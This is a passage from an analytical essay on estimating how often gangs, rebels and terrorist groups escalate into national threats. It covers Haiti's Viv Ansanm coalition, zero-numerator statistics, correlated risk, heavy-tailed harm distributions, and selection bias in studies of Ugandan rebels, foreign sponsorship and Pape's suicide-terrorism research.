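Haiti's gangs also became a national threat by joining together. Until 2023, two coalitions, the G9 and G-Pèp, fought over Port-au-Prince. Each had several semi-autonomous gangs with their own leaders and territory. Crisis Group's *Haïti : démanteler l’alliance meurtrière des gangs* (2025) describes how gang leaders kept negotiating during the fighting to limit their losses, while mediators arranged pacts that divided contested areas.

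An outside threat helped complete the merger. In October 2023 the UN Security Council authorised a security mission led by Kenya. ACLED, an organisation that monitors political violence, reports in *Viv Ansanm* (2024) that the gangs saw the mission as a danger and joined forces before the troops arrived. The new coalition, Viv Ansanm, besieged the capital in early 2024, and Prime Minister Ariel Henry resigned. The truce also let the gangs put more effort into making money and resisting the police. The UN reports that the gangs remain rivals but routinely pool personnel, firepower and logistics against security forces.

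ODNI's *Viv Ansanm* (2025), a US intelligence profile, reported that the coalition controlled more than 90 percent of Port-au-Prince by December 2025. Four months later, Haiti's police chief said gangs controlled 72 percent of the metropolitan area (Odigène, 2026, *PNH Chief Says Gangs Control 72% of Metropolitan Area*). The two figures may cover different areas, and a police chief has an interest in showing progress. By either estimate, the coalition held territory. It had not defeated the government, because a transitional administration replaced Henry and the gangs were still seeking an amnesty and places for their allies.

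Police pressure then turned some of the gangs against one another. *Haiti* (2026), a report by BINUH, the UN office in the country, describes how security operations drove the Tokyo gang out of its base in Delmas. In February 2026 the gang moved to another part of the capital and set up a checkpoint to extort passing trucks. Three nearby gangs that made money from the same traffic objected, while two others backed Tokyo. After six days of fighting in March, one of the three opposing gangs changed sides. By the end of July the clashes and related operations had killed at least 613 people, 399 of them associated with gangs.

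El Salvador sent some 2,500 troops to Haiti in October, and on 19 November Haitian forces began an operation to retake Martissant, a district that gangs had held for five years. Police said that at least 34 suspected gang members died in the fighting (ABC News, *Heavy fighting erupts in Haiti as armed forces fight gangs*, 2026). It is too early to tell whether this pressure will break the gang coalition or push its members back together, as the threat of a foreign mission did in 2023.

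Alliances also make it easier to attack a government for political ends. *Logics of Violence in Cartel–State Conflict* distinguishes between violence meant to get better terms from corrupt officials and violence meant to change the law. A cartel that bombs a city to stop extraditions takes the punishment alone, while every trafficker benefits if the law changes, so rivals in a turf war will each prefer to leave the attacks to somebody else. Violence meant to change the law was more prominent in Colombia, where the cartels had joined a mutual-protection organisation at the outset, than in Mexico or Rio de Janeiro.

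The right unit to count depends on the level of escalation being studied. Haitian gangs controlled neighbourhoods before they formed a coalition, so an analyst can count them individually when asking how many gangs hold territory. They brought down a prime minister only as a coalition, so the coalition is the unit for that outcome. A gang that joined after the siege should not count as a separate case of a small group growing into a national threat.

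Medellín poses a similar problem. Its 350 combos sit below 17 to 19 larger criminal organisations called razones, which supply drugs wholesale and help regulate disputes. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, reports that nearly all combos ally with a razón. But most combos choose their own leaders and keep their own profits, so counting each razón and its allies as a single gang would be a mistake. If a razón and twenty combos began fighting the police under one command, the case for counting them together would be much stronger.

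### From 0.03 to 3 percent

The local counts give a rough range for how often criminal groups seriously challenge a state. The numerator generously counts all nine of Mexico's major trafficking organisations and all 26 gangs in and around Port-au-Prince as having done so. The denominators add the US estimate for 2012, the 400 combos of greater Medellín, Crisis Group's 543 Mexican groups and 200 Haitian gangs.

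| Places included | Haitian gangs counted separately | The 26 gangs counted as one coalition |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 35 of 31,843 (0.11%) | 10 of 31,818 (0.03%) |
| Without the United States | 35 of 1,143 (3.1%) | 10 of 1,118 (0.9%) |

Including American gangs lowers the rate about 28-fold, because they make up 96 percent of the total. Police agencies in the US survey reported 2,363 gang-related homicides in 2012, about one for every 13 gangs. Even if every victim had died in a battle with police, at most 94 gangs could have reached the threshold of 25 deaths. The reports are incomplete, but the number of gangs that actually reached it is probably close to zero.

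The 3.1 percent is probably too high for criminal groups worldwide. The calculation includes Mexico and Haiti because their gangs are notorious, and adding ordinary gangs from other countries would increase the number of gangs much faster than the number that escalated. The Medellín and Haitian figures also leave out gangs that formed and failed before anyone counted them. For a new street gang in a country where gangs rarely fight the police, a rate well below 1 percent is a reasonable starting point. In Port-au-Prince, where gangs already fight soldiers and control much of the city, local evidence is a better starting point.

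## Turning counts into the chance that at least one group escalates

If the escalation rate is well below 1 percent, a single street gang is unlikely to escalate, but a government with thousands of gangs on its territory has to worry about whether any of them will. To estimate that chance, an analyst needs the rate per group, the number of groups, and some idea of whether groups tend to escalate at the same time.

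### How uncertain the rates are

A 95 percent confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true rates that could easily have produced the observed count. For Lewis's count in Uganda, where 4 of 16 groups became viable, it runs from about 7 to 52 percent. Lewis set out to find every group, so the interval matters less for describing Uganda's past than for applying the 25 percent to another country or to the next group that forms. For the Armed Groups Dataset, in which 78 of 1,274 pairs passed 1,000 battle deaths in a year, the interval is only about 5 to 8 percent.

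The narrower interval may not be the more trustworthy one. Both intervals account only for chance and assume that the list is complete. If the Armed Groups Dataset is missing half of the failures, the rate drops to about 3 percent, which is outside its interval. Adding more groups of the kind already recorded would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the true rate. In Uganda, chance is the bigger problem, since four more undiscovered failures would lower the rate only from 25 to 20 percent.

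Some outcomes have never happened in the record, such as an Atlantic pirate crew overthrowing a government. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule for such cases, the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

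The rule comes from asking how high the rate could be before a clean record would be surprising. If each case has a chance p of going wrong, the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. For the roughly 60 Atlantic crews, the upper limit on p is therefore also 5 percent. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 groups, none of which escalated. No list of rebel or terrorist groups discussed so far is that long.

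### From one group to many

The same reasoning gives the risk for a whole population. If N groups each have a chance p of escalating, and what happens to one has no bearing on the others, then

chance that at least one escalates = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.1 percent and N is 1,000 groups, the chance that at least one escalates is about 63 percent. The expected number of escalations is N × p, which here is one.

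| Number of groups | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, applied this formula to attacks instead of groups to find out whether the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people by their count, was an outlier. They removed it from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, fitted several curves to the sizes of the rest, and estimated that any one deadly attack had between 9 and 35 chances in a million of being that large. Over 13,274 attacks, that gives an 11 to 35 percent chance of at least one that large.

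Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 depended heavily on the number of attacks. The chance of another attack on that scale was 4 to 12 percent with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19 to 46 percent with 2,000, and 64 to 94 percent with 10,000.

Leaving failed groups out of the data usually has little effect on the estimated chance that at least one group escalates, as long as the escalation rate p and the number of groups N come from the same list. Suppose newspapers record 100 groups in a country, two of which escalated, and fieldwork later finds 300 more that failed. The rate falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, but N rises from 100 to 400. The chance of at least one escalation in a similar future population is 87 percent either way. An analyst who combines the newspaper rate with the fieldwork count gets over 99.9 percent, and one who combines the fieldwork rate with the newspaper count gets 39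 percent. Missing failures are therefore mostly a problem when analysts judge a single group or mix sources.

Using a rule-of-three limit in the formula is also a mistake. If each of 100 new pirate crews had a 5 percent chance of overthrowing a government, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 99 percent. But 5 percent was the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, not the most likely one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that such limits can produce misleading results in further calculations, and that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting recommendations.

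The pirates illustrate both problems. An analyst who starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then updates on the 60 failures, gets a 62 percent chance that at least one of the next 100 crews succeeds. The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral assumption, gives 39 percent. Neither figure is believable, because pirate crews did not want to govern. The paper advises including such knowledge in the estimate from the start, since it is "better to be candid than conservative".

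*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying several upper limits makes an estimate even more pessimistic. If an analyst multiplies the upper limit for starting a war by the upper limit for winning one, the result is right only if both rates are near the top of their ranges.

### When groups escalate together

We calculated the 63 percent figure by assuming that 1,000 groups escalate or fail independently. Suppose instead that groups can escalate only under certain conditions, such as a collapsing army, that these conditions have a 10 percent chance of occurring, and that each group then has a 1 percent chance of escalating. The average chance per group is still 0.1 percent, and the expected number of escalations is still one. But the chance that at least one group escalates falls to about 10 percent, and when the conditions do occur, about ten groups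 escalate on average.

| 1,000 groups, average p of 0.1% | Independent | Shared conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of escalations | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 10% |
| Chance of at least five | 0.4% | 9.7% |

Dependence makes a peaceful decade more likely and a disastrous one much more likely. A government that plans for one insurgency at a time would do reasonably well in the first column. In the second column, it would rarely need its plan, but the plan would be far too small when it did.

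Escalations cluster when groups face good or bad conditions at the same time. Copies of an AI system that run on the same weights would be an extreme case. Differences between groups do not cause clustering by themselves. If 100 of the 1,000 groups always had a 1 percent chance of escalating and the other 900 had none, the average would still be 0.1 percent and the chance of at least one escalation would stay at 63 percent.

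Terrorist attacks do cluster in this way. Clauset and Woodard counted 180 deadly attacks worldwide in 1999 and 3,555 in 2006, all but 673 of the latter in Iraq or Afghanistan. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) also reports significant correlations over time in how often severe attacks occurred. *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013) records that commentators objected when Clauset and Woodard treated attacks as independent. Clauset and Woodard had themselves written that taking the assumption literally would be foolish at the smallest scale or over extremely long periods, though they thought the data supported it worldwide over several decades.

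Wars between states seem closer to independent. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) finds that, with a few caveats, they begin roughly as a Poisson process, meaning at random moments but at a steady average rate. Independence is much harder to justify for armed groups inside one country, because they face the same army and often buy weapons from the same dealers.

Escalation by one group can also make escalation by another less likely. An army that concentrates on the strongest rebel group may leave the others alone, and two gangs fighting over one district cannot both win it. Without data on several groups over many years, an analyst can rarely measure the net effect. It is more honest to report the risk both under independence and under a plausible shared shock.

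### Rates per group, per year and per country

To convert a lifetime rate into a yearly one, suppose a country has 20 active rebel groups that last five years on average, so four new groups replace four old ones each year. Suppose also that 6 percent of groups, close to Rubin and Malone's figure, pass 1,000 battle deaths in at least one year of their existence.

| Unit | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
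| One group, whole life | Assumed | 6% |
| One group, one year | 6% ÷ 5 | 1.2% |
| The country, one year | 1 − (1 − 0.012)^20 | 21% |
| The country, ten years | 1 − (1 − 0.012)^200 | 91% |

An analyst who mistook the 6 percent for a yearly rate would put the country's risk for one year at 71 percent. Dividing by five is an approximation that works only if the rate is small and the risk is about the same in each year of a group's life. If groups that escalate mostly do so early, a country with mostly new groups faces a higher risk than the table shows. The figures in the last two rows also depend on groups escalating independently of one another.

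People react differently to the same risk when it is stated over different periods. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) remarks that an 11 to 35 percent chance over 40 years sounds ominous, while the equivalent daily chance of around 1 in 100,000 seems harmless, and describes neither scale as useful. A yearly chance, here between 0.3 and 1.1 percent, at least matches the period over which governments set budgets.

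In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) directly estimated the yearly chance that a conflict already under way will escalate. They compared battle deaths in each year of a conflict with deaths in the next, using data from 1946 to 2008. For each additional year, they estimated a 1 percent chance that fighting becomes about ten times as deadly or worse, and a 10 percent chance that it becomes roughly twice as deadly. Rustad counted 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of a tenfold increase, the chance that at least one would escalate that much within a year would be about 46 percent.

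That figure needs a correction for survivorship. A year-to-year comparison requires at least 25 deaths in both years, so when a conflict fades away, its final year can't be compared with the next. The researchers had 1,714 years of civil war but only 1,415 comparisons, and 111 of their 299 civil wars were left out because they lasted a single year. Counting each final year as a year without escalation lowers the yearly risk of a tenfold increase from 1 percent to about 0.8 percent, and the chance of at least one such increase among 61 conflicts to about 40 percent. A tenfold increase can also be small in absolute terms, such as from 30 deaths to 300.

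### Why a few groups and events do most of the harm

Escalations differ enormously in how much harm they do, which the calculations so far have ignored. The distribution of harm has a heavy tail, meaning that cases far above the average are much more common than a bell curve would allow. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch studied 9,101 fatal terrorist attacks and found an average of just over four deaths. The September 11 attack on New York killed more than 600 times as many people and accounts for about 7 percent of all deaths in their data.

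They describe the sizes of the larger attacks with a power law, in which the frequency of events of size x is proportional to x^−α. The exponent α determines how fast large events become rare. The number of events of at least size x is proportional to x^−(α − 1). For attacks with 12 or more deaths they estimated α at 2.38, so multiplying the minimum death toll by ten makes attacks about 24 times as rare. To show how strange such distributions are, they calculate that if Americans' heights followed a power law with about the same average as now, some 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

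The paper also tested whether the factors that predict where terrorism occurs can predict how deadly it is. A typical statistical model based on politics and income never predicted as many as ten deaths for any attack, although the deadliest attack killed 2,749 people. A model can therefore forecast the number of attacks reasonably well and still miss most of the danger.

Bohorquez, Gourley and colleagues (2009), in *Common ecology quantifies human insurgency*, found that event sizes within nine modern wars followed power laws with exponents clustering around 2.5. They explained the pattern with a model in which fighters continually join into larger clusters and break up again, and larger clusters carry out deadlier attacks. Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018), in *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, extended the work to 273 conflicts and 60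 terrorist organisations. The typical exponent was again 2.5, but exponents for the middle 95 percent of conflicts ranged from 1.6 to 4.0.

Exponents across that range imply very different chances of a large event. With an exponent of 1.6, one event in four is at least ten times as large as the smallest one the power law covers. With 2.5 it is one in 32, and with 4.0 it is one in 1,000. Knowing only that conflicts "follow a power law" therefore does not give a useful forecast for any particular conflict.

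In 50 of the 273 conflicts that Spagat and colleagues studied, no single event had killed more than 20 people, and they warn that even these conflicts could still produce very large events. But they included only conflicts with at least 30 recorded events, which left out nearly three-quarters of the 997 in the original data, and only terrorist organisations with at least 30 attacks. Their warning therefore applies to groups that have already lasted a while. It is weak evidence about a group that has made two attacks, since most such groups probably never make 30.

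Harm is concentrated in a few groups, as it is in a few events. Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, examined 910 groups and found that the 131 most prolific, or 14 percent, carried out 85 percent of the attacks. The prolific groups' attacks were not deadlier. A group's first deadly attack killed about seven people on average, while deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 killed about five. But groups attacked more often as their attacks accumulated. The median wait for the next attack fell from 124 days after a group's first to 35 days after its twelfth and 21 days after its twenty-fifth.

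They explain this by recruitment. An attack attracts new members, who form new cells that plan attacks at the same time as the existing cells. Survivorship bias may account for some of the apparent acceleration, because only groups that reached a twenty-fifth attack can contribute to the last figure, and those groups may have been faster from the start. It probably does not explain all of the acceleration, since none of the groups in the sample steadily slowed down.

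The finding that attack size does not depend on group size conflicts with the model of merging and splitting clusters, which implies that small groups cannot carry out very large attacks. It also means that anyone who watches only the biggest organisations will miss some of the worst attacks. Clauset and Gleditsch thought the need for human planners would always limit the number of attacks, and that even cyberterrorism would not become scalable "without advances in general artificial intelligence".

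Whole wars differ even more in size. In the data behind *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, the median civil war had 684 battle deaths in total, while the Chinese civil war had more than a million between 1946 and 1949. Length does not explain the difference. By 2008, the Oromo Liberation Front had been fighting the Ethiopian government for 25 years, with about 650 deaths in total. When the researchers simulated civil wars that kept their first-year intensity throughout, too few had between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths. When they let the intensity rise and fall as it had in real wars, the simulated sizes closely matched the historical ones.

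They also found that civil wars with more than about 500 deaths in a year tended to become less deadly the next year, perhaps because rebels run out of recruits or money. Wars between states showed no such tendency. Even with this tendency in the model, simulated civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria mostly ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000 deaths. That range is too wide for the model to give a useful estimate of the toll of any single future war.

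### Doubts about power laws

A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and for years many researchers drew the line and measured its slope. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), a study of losses from cyberattacks, explains why this can give badly wrong results. The few largest events fluctuate a great deal, and the power law often holds only above some minimum size, so including smaller events distorts the slope. Other heavy-tailed curves may also fit better, so the study tests the power law against the log-normal distribution and against a power law with a cut-off that makes the very largest events rarer.

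Many published power laws fail such tests. Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter, quoted in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Rah Power Laws*, complained in *Science* that the "overwhelming majority" of those examined had failed statistical testing. For armed conflict, Zwetsloot (2018), in *Testing Richardson's Law*, checked 16 datasets with 700,000 violent events and found that power laws sometimes fit well and sometimes did not. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) found that the pattern in terrorism holds for attacks grouped by weapon or by the target country's level of development, but not for attacks grouped by region or tactic.

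Spagat and colleagues reply that no real conflict follows an exact formula, so a strict test will reject almost any formula given enough data. They prefer to judge a curve by its predictions. They fitted curves to a third of their conflicts and used those curves to predict the mix of small and large events in the rest, and the power law did better than the log-normal. This is a good defence for events of ordinary size, but their predictions were noticeably weaker for the largest events, which matter most for risk.

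The estimated chance of a very large attack depends on which curve is fitted. In Clauset and Woodard's data, statistical tests could not separate the power law from the log-normal, yet the power law gave about a 30 to 35 percent chance of an attack on the scale of New York and the log-normal gave 11 percent. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) fits only the power law, because the model of merging and splitting groups predicts one. Its exponents may be accurate, but it cannot show that the power law fits better than alternatives it did not test.

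These doubts also affect attempts to fill gaps in the record. Friedman (2014) used power laws to estimate casualties in the American Indian Wars between 1776 and 1890, reasoning that if violent events follow a known pattern, a shortage of events of some size shows how many are missing. This method could correct for poor coverage where fieldwork is impossible, but only if events followed a power law in the range where the records are thin, which nobody can check from the same records. It also estimates missing violence, not missing groups, so it doesn't count a band that soldiers broke up before its first attack.

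The evidence for heavy tails is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Clauset and Woodard found that an attack nearly six times as deadly as the next largest was unsurprising under every curve they tried. An analyst can safely assume that a few cases will dominate the total harm, but should run any estimate of extreme events with at least two curves.

### When a low base rate is reassuring

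For a police commander who deals with three gangs, a rate of 0.1 percent is reassuring. The chance that at least one of them escalates is about 0.3 percent, and it would stay below 1 percent even if the true rate were three times as high. The true rate is usually lower than the recorded one because of survivorship bias, since records miss groups that failed.

The same rate is little reassurance to a national government facing 1,000 groups, and even less if the number is growing. If the groups escalate independently, the chance that at least one does so rises from 63 percent with 1,000 groups to 95 percent with 3,000, even though no group has become more dangerous.

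Severity can outweigh rarity too. Suppose one kind of group has a 10 percent chance of starting a conflict that kills 100 people, and another has a 0.1 percent chance of starting one that kills 100,000. The expected toll is 10 deaths per group of the first kind and 100 per group of the second. An official who ranked the two by how often they escalate would put money toward the first kind when the second has the higher expected toll.

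A low rate is least reassuring when all the data come from quiet times. In the example of shared conditions, nine periods in ten are calm. An analyst who watched 1,000 groups through one of those calm periods would see no escalations, and the rule of three would put the upper limit at 0.3 percent. Once conditions turned bad, the true rate would be 1 percent, more than three times that limit. The rule fails here because it assumes the groups are independent, and all 1,000 lived through the same calm period. Adding another 1,000 groups from that period would lower the limit to 0.15 percent, even further from the rate in bad conditions. The analyst would learn more from 50 groups that lived through a coup or the collapse of an army.

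## Comparing escalated groups with failed ones to find causes

An analyst can learn from a base rate how often groups escalate, but not which ones will or why. To learn why, researchers have to compare groups that escalated with groups that failed.

Yoweri Museveni began the rebellion that made him president of Uganda in 1986 with 26 men. Larson and Lewis report that most of the former rebel leaders interviewed for Lewis's research had believed they could take power too, and that most cited Museveni's victory. They had drawn their lesson from one famous success, which none of the sixteen groups that formed after 1986 repeated.

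The sixteen groups had other things in common, such as little or no foreign help in their first two years. A historian who read only about the four viable groups might conclude that rebels do better without such help.

| Foreign support in first two years | Viable | Failed | Share viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| Substantial | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

All four viable groups and all twelve failures had this trait, so it cannot explain why the four did better. No group had early foreign support, so the table also can't show whether that would have helped. A researcher would need groups from other countries to find out.

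### The argument over studying only successes

Geddes's warning about selecting on the outcome became standard advice in political science. Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba put it most strongly in their 1994 textbook *Designing Social Inquiry*. If every case has the same outcome, they wrote, "nothing whatsoever can be learned about the causes of the dependent variable" (the outcome). Their advice on such designs was "avoid them!" Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, quote both passages and argue that critics of such designs went too far.

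One example is Geddes's test of Theda Skocpol's argument in *States and Social Revolutions*. Skocpol had explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly by military pressure from abroad. Geddes pointed out that many countries have faced such pressure without a revolution. She took Latin American countries whose villages and landowners resembled those in Skocpol's theory, listed the wars in which they had been invaded or had lost territory, and looked for a revolution within twenty years. A revolution followed only one of the eight defeats, Bolivia's in 1935. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat.

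Collier and Mahoney reply that Skocpol limited her theory to wealthy agrarian states that had never been colonies, and that she explicitly excluded Mexico and Bolivia. Geddes's result may therefore show only that revolutions have different causes in different places.

Researchers who study armed groups face the same difficulty in choosing which failed groups to compare. The Lord's Resistance Army and a cell of environmental saboteurs probably differ in so many ways that comparing them would explain little. The right comparison also depends on the stage of escalation being studied. To find out why some small wars become large ones, a researcher using the Armed Groups Dataset should compare the 78 pairs that passed 1,000 battle deaths in a year with the 182 that passed 25 but never reached 1,000. The other 1,014 pairs never passed 25 and belong in a study of how small wars start.

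Collier and Mahoney also describe a bias that arises when researchers compare only cases with high scores on the outcome. In their illustration, the slope relating a cause to its outcome is 0.77 across all cases, but 0.18 among the cases with the highest outcomes. A case with little of the cause can be in the high-outcome group only if other factors raised its outcome, so the cause looks weaker within that group than it is.

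Suppose more recruits usually make a rebellion deadlier. Among wars with more than 1,000 deaths, the groups with few recruits will mostly have had some other advantage, such as an enemy army that fell apart. A researcher who studies only these wars will underrate the effect of recruitment and may also overrate the special circumstances of each war, an error that Collier and Mahoney call "complexification based on extreme cases". They suspect this error in Michael Porter's study of ten successful trading nations, which concluded that each nation's issues were unique.

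This selection bias should make a relationship look weaker, but Geddes found a stronger link between labour repression and growth in fast-growing East Asia than in developing countries generally. Collier and Mahoney therefore doubt that the bias explains the contrast. They suspect that it came partly from which countries Geddes included and how she scored Chile and Argentina. Their objection weakens her example, but researchers still need to study failed cases.

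### Ethnicity and the survival of Ugandan rebels

Several studies have found that civil wars are more common where members of an ethnic group live close together. A common explanation is that people who share a grievance against the government form rebel groups. Lewis (2017), in *How Does Ethnic Rebellion Start?*, found that ethnic mobilisation mattered little when rebel groups in Uganda were forming but did matter afterwards.

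Larson and Lewis tested whether conditions in a county predicted where groups formed. They tried terrain, distance from the border, poverty, exclusion from central government and ethnic make-up, among other factors, and none made a statistically significant difference. Groups started all over the country, including near the capital.

Areas where armed groups became viable were less ethnically diverse, on average, than areas where they failed. Larson and Lewis used a standard diversity score, the chance that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups. It averaged 0.20 where armed groups became viable and 0.47 where they failed.

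They attribute this to how news travels between relatives. In much of rural Africa, people marry outside their clan but within their ethnic group, so in an area with one main group, family ties can link villages dozens of miles apart. Rumours that the rebels are strong spread quickly along these ties, and people who inform on the rebels risk punishment from their community. In a mixed area, the rumours may never reach some communities, and people there have less reason to keep quiet.

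Researchers cannot tell from data on viable groups alone whether a factor helps groups form or helps them survive. Suppose 100 armed groups form in districts with one main ethnic group and 40 of them become viable, while 100 form in mixed districts and 10 become viable. Rebellions start equally often in both kinds of district, but a researcher with data on only the 50 viable groups will see that 80 percent came from districts with one main ethnic group, and may conclude that people there are four times as likely to start a rebellion.

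The mistake could lead a government to choose the wrong policy. If ethnic grievances caused groups to form, the obvious remedy would be to address those grievances. If groups form everywhere and survive where villagers keep quiet about them, the government needs better local information, which is what Lewis recommends. According to Merriman, Lewis thinks Museveni understood this. Every Ugandan village has a security representative, and in early 2020 no rebel group was operating in the country.

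The evidence is thin because there were only sixteen groups. A factor would need a strong effect to show up in so few cases, so some that Larson and Lewis rejected may still influence where groups form. The difference in diversity scores has a p-value of 0.03, but they tested only for a difference in the expected direction. Testing for a difference in either direction would double the p-value to about 0.06, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

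*Janet I. Lewis, How Insurgency Begins*, a review of her book, objects to Lewis's claim that ethnicity helps to spread information but otherwise hardly shapes rebellion. The reviewer argues that she neglects older research on how kinship creates solidarity. Solidarity would also help rebels survive in areas with one main ethnic group, so the diversity scores fit both explanations.

### Do foreign sponsors cause escalation?

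Rubin and Malone had far more cases than Lewis and a much stronger pattern to explain. They recorded whether each group in the Armed Groups Dataset had ever received support from a foreign state, such as weapons, money, training or a safe haven.

| | Passed 25 battle deaths in a year | Did not | Total | Share that escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign sponsor | 169 | 159 | 328 | 52% |
| No foreign sponsor | 91 | 855 | 946 | 10% |

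A researcher with data on only the 260 pairs that escalated would see that 65 percent had sponsors but would have nothing to compare this with. Among the failures, 16 percent had sponsors.

But sponsors may choose groups that are likely to escalate anyway. Foreign governments take risks when they back rebels, so they have reason to prefer groups with experienced fighters and clear leadership. Some groups, such as Shining Path in Peru and the Maoists in Nepal, escalated without a sponsor. The Abu Nidal Organization never escalated, despite help from Egypt, Iraq and Libya.

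Rubin and Malone tested this by asking how well sponsorship predicts escalation once a model includes the traits that attract sponsors, such as combat experience, a political wing, ethnic ties abroad and the wealth of neighbouring countries. They fitted three models to 1,082 pairs and tested them on the remaining 192.

| Model | Deviance | AUC on the 192 test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship only | 897 | 0.72 |
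| Traits only | 782 | 0.897 |
| Traits and sponsorship | 692 | 0.921 |

Deviance measures how badly a model fits the data, so lower is better. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen pair that escalated than to a randomly chosen pair that did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Rubin and Malone emphasise that AUC rises only slightly, from 0.897 to 0.921. They conclude that sponsorship adds little, and that governments are unlikely to prevent civil wars by cutting off foreign support, though doing so might delay them or make them less deadly.

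The article's deviance figures suggest that adding sponsorship significantly improved the model, although the article describes the improvement as not significant. Adding a useless variable to a model like this lowers deviance by about 1 on average, and by more than 3.84 only one time in twenty. Adding sponsorship lowered it by 90.6. Groups that fight the same government are not fully independent cases, so the standard test overstates the evidence somewhat, but the result would lose significance only if the test overstated the evidence more than twentyfold.

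The traits seem to account for much of the original pattern. If the 1,082 pairs escalated at the same rate as the full sample, a model with no predictors would have a deviance of about 1,095. Adding sponsorship to that model lowers the deviance by 198, while adding it to a model that already includes the traits lowers it by 90.6. By this rough measure, the traits account for a little over half of what sponsorship predicts.

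AUC is a poor measure of whether a cause matters because it depends only on how a model ranks the cases. The traits already rank them well, and sponsorship might be part of the reason. Suppose experienced fighters attract a sponsor whose weapons turn a small campaign into a war. Combat experience would predict the war quite well, so adding sponsorship would improve the prediction only slightly, even though the war would not have happened without the weapons.

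Timing causes a problem in the other direction, because the dataset records whether a group ever had a sponsor, even one who arrived after the war had started. Rubin and Malone cite another dataset in which 81 of 126 sponsored groups that fought civil wars had received their first support before reaching 25 deaths. If the same share applied here, about 109 of the 169 sponsored pairs that escalated had a sponsor beforehand. Moving the other 60 to the unsponsored row changes the escalation rates to 41 percent with a sponsor and 15 percent without. Late sponsors could therefore explain about half of the original fivefold difference.

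Sponsorship is a useful warning sign, and it probably adds information that a group's other traits do not provide. It is still unclear whether sponsorship causes escalation, so the evidence does not fully support the policy advice.

### Pape on suicide terrorism

Robert Pape's research on suicide terrorism led to the best-known dispute about selecting on the outcome in the study of political violence. For *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2003), Pape compiled a list of every suicide attack worldwide from 1980 to 2001. Nearly all belonged to campaigns to make a democracy withdraw its forces from land that the attackers saw as their own. Pape argued that suicide attacks had become more common because terrorists had learned that such attacks work, and warned that occupying more countries could lead to more of them.

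Testing whether suicide attacks work requires comparing suicide campaigns with campaigns in which similar groups used other methods, and Pape's data contained none of the latter. *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues, 2008) concentrates on the link between suicide attacks and occupation, which has the same problem. By its count, 178 of 188 suicide attacks were aimed at ending an occupation. That shows how often suicide attackers had this motive, but not how much an occupation raises the risk of suicide attacks, which a government deciding whether to send troops needs to know.

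Pape mentioned 4,155 terrorist attacks of all kinds in the period but gave no motive for the 3,967 that were not suicide attacks. Ashworth and colleagues calculated the results under the two most extreme assumptions about those attacks.

| Other attacks aimed at ending an occupation | Suicide share of attacks with that aim | Suicide share of the rest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,967 | 178 of 4,145 (4.3%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | −95.7 points |
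| None | 178 of 178 (100%) | 10 of 3,977 (0.3%) | +99.7 points |

They give the upper limit as 94.4 points, but the limit calculated from their own counts is 99.7. The error doesn't affect their argument that the data alone are consistent with almost any relationship.

Outside knowledge narrows this range considerably. The difference is negative only if more than 94.7 percent of the other attacks were also aimed at ending an occupation. That seems unlikely, since many terrorists in those years were fighting their own governments over ideology. If half of the other attacks had that aim, suicide attacks would make up 8 percent of the attacks against occupation and 0.5 percent of the rest. Pape was therefore probably right that suicide attacks and the aim of ending an occupation are correlated, but his data were not enough to measure how strongly.

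Even full data on all 4,155 attacks would not explain why people turn to terrorism. Ashworth and colleagues note that explaining this would require data on groups with similar grievances that never used terrorism.

In his reply, *Methods and Findings in the Study of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), Pape called the charge "simply wrong" because he had collected every suicide attack, not a sample. This does not answer the criticism, because a complete list of suicide attacks contains no attacks of other kinds to compare them with.

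Pape's other defence was that occupation seemed to be a necessary condition for suicide terrorism. In a letter to the *Chicago Maroon*, a student newspaper, he wrote that if occupation were a matter of chance, like a coin toss, a result like his would occur less than once in 55,000 trials. In a rejoinder, Ashworth and colleagues imagine a medical examiner who makes the same calculation after finding that all 16 people who died in a city last week drank water.

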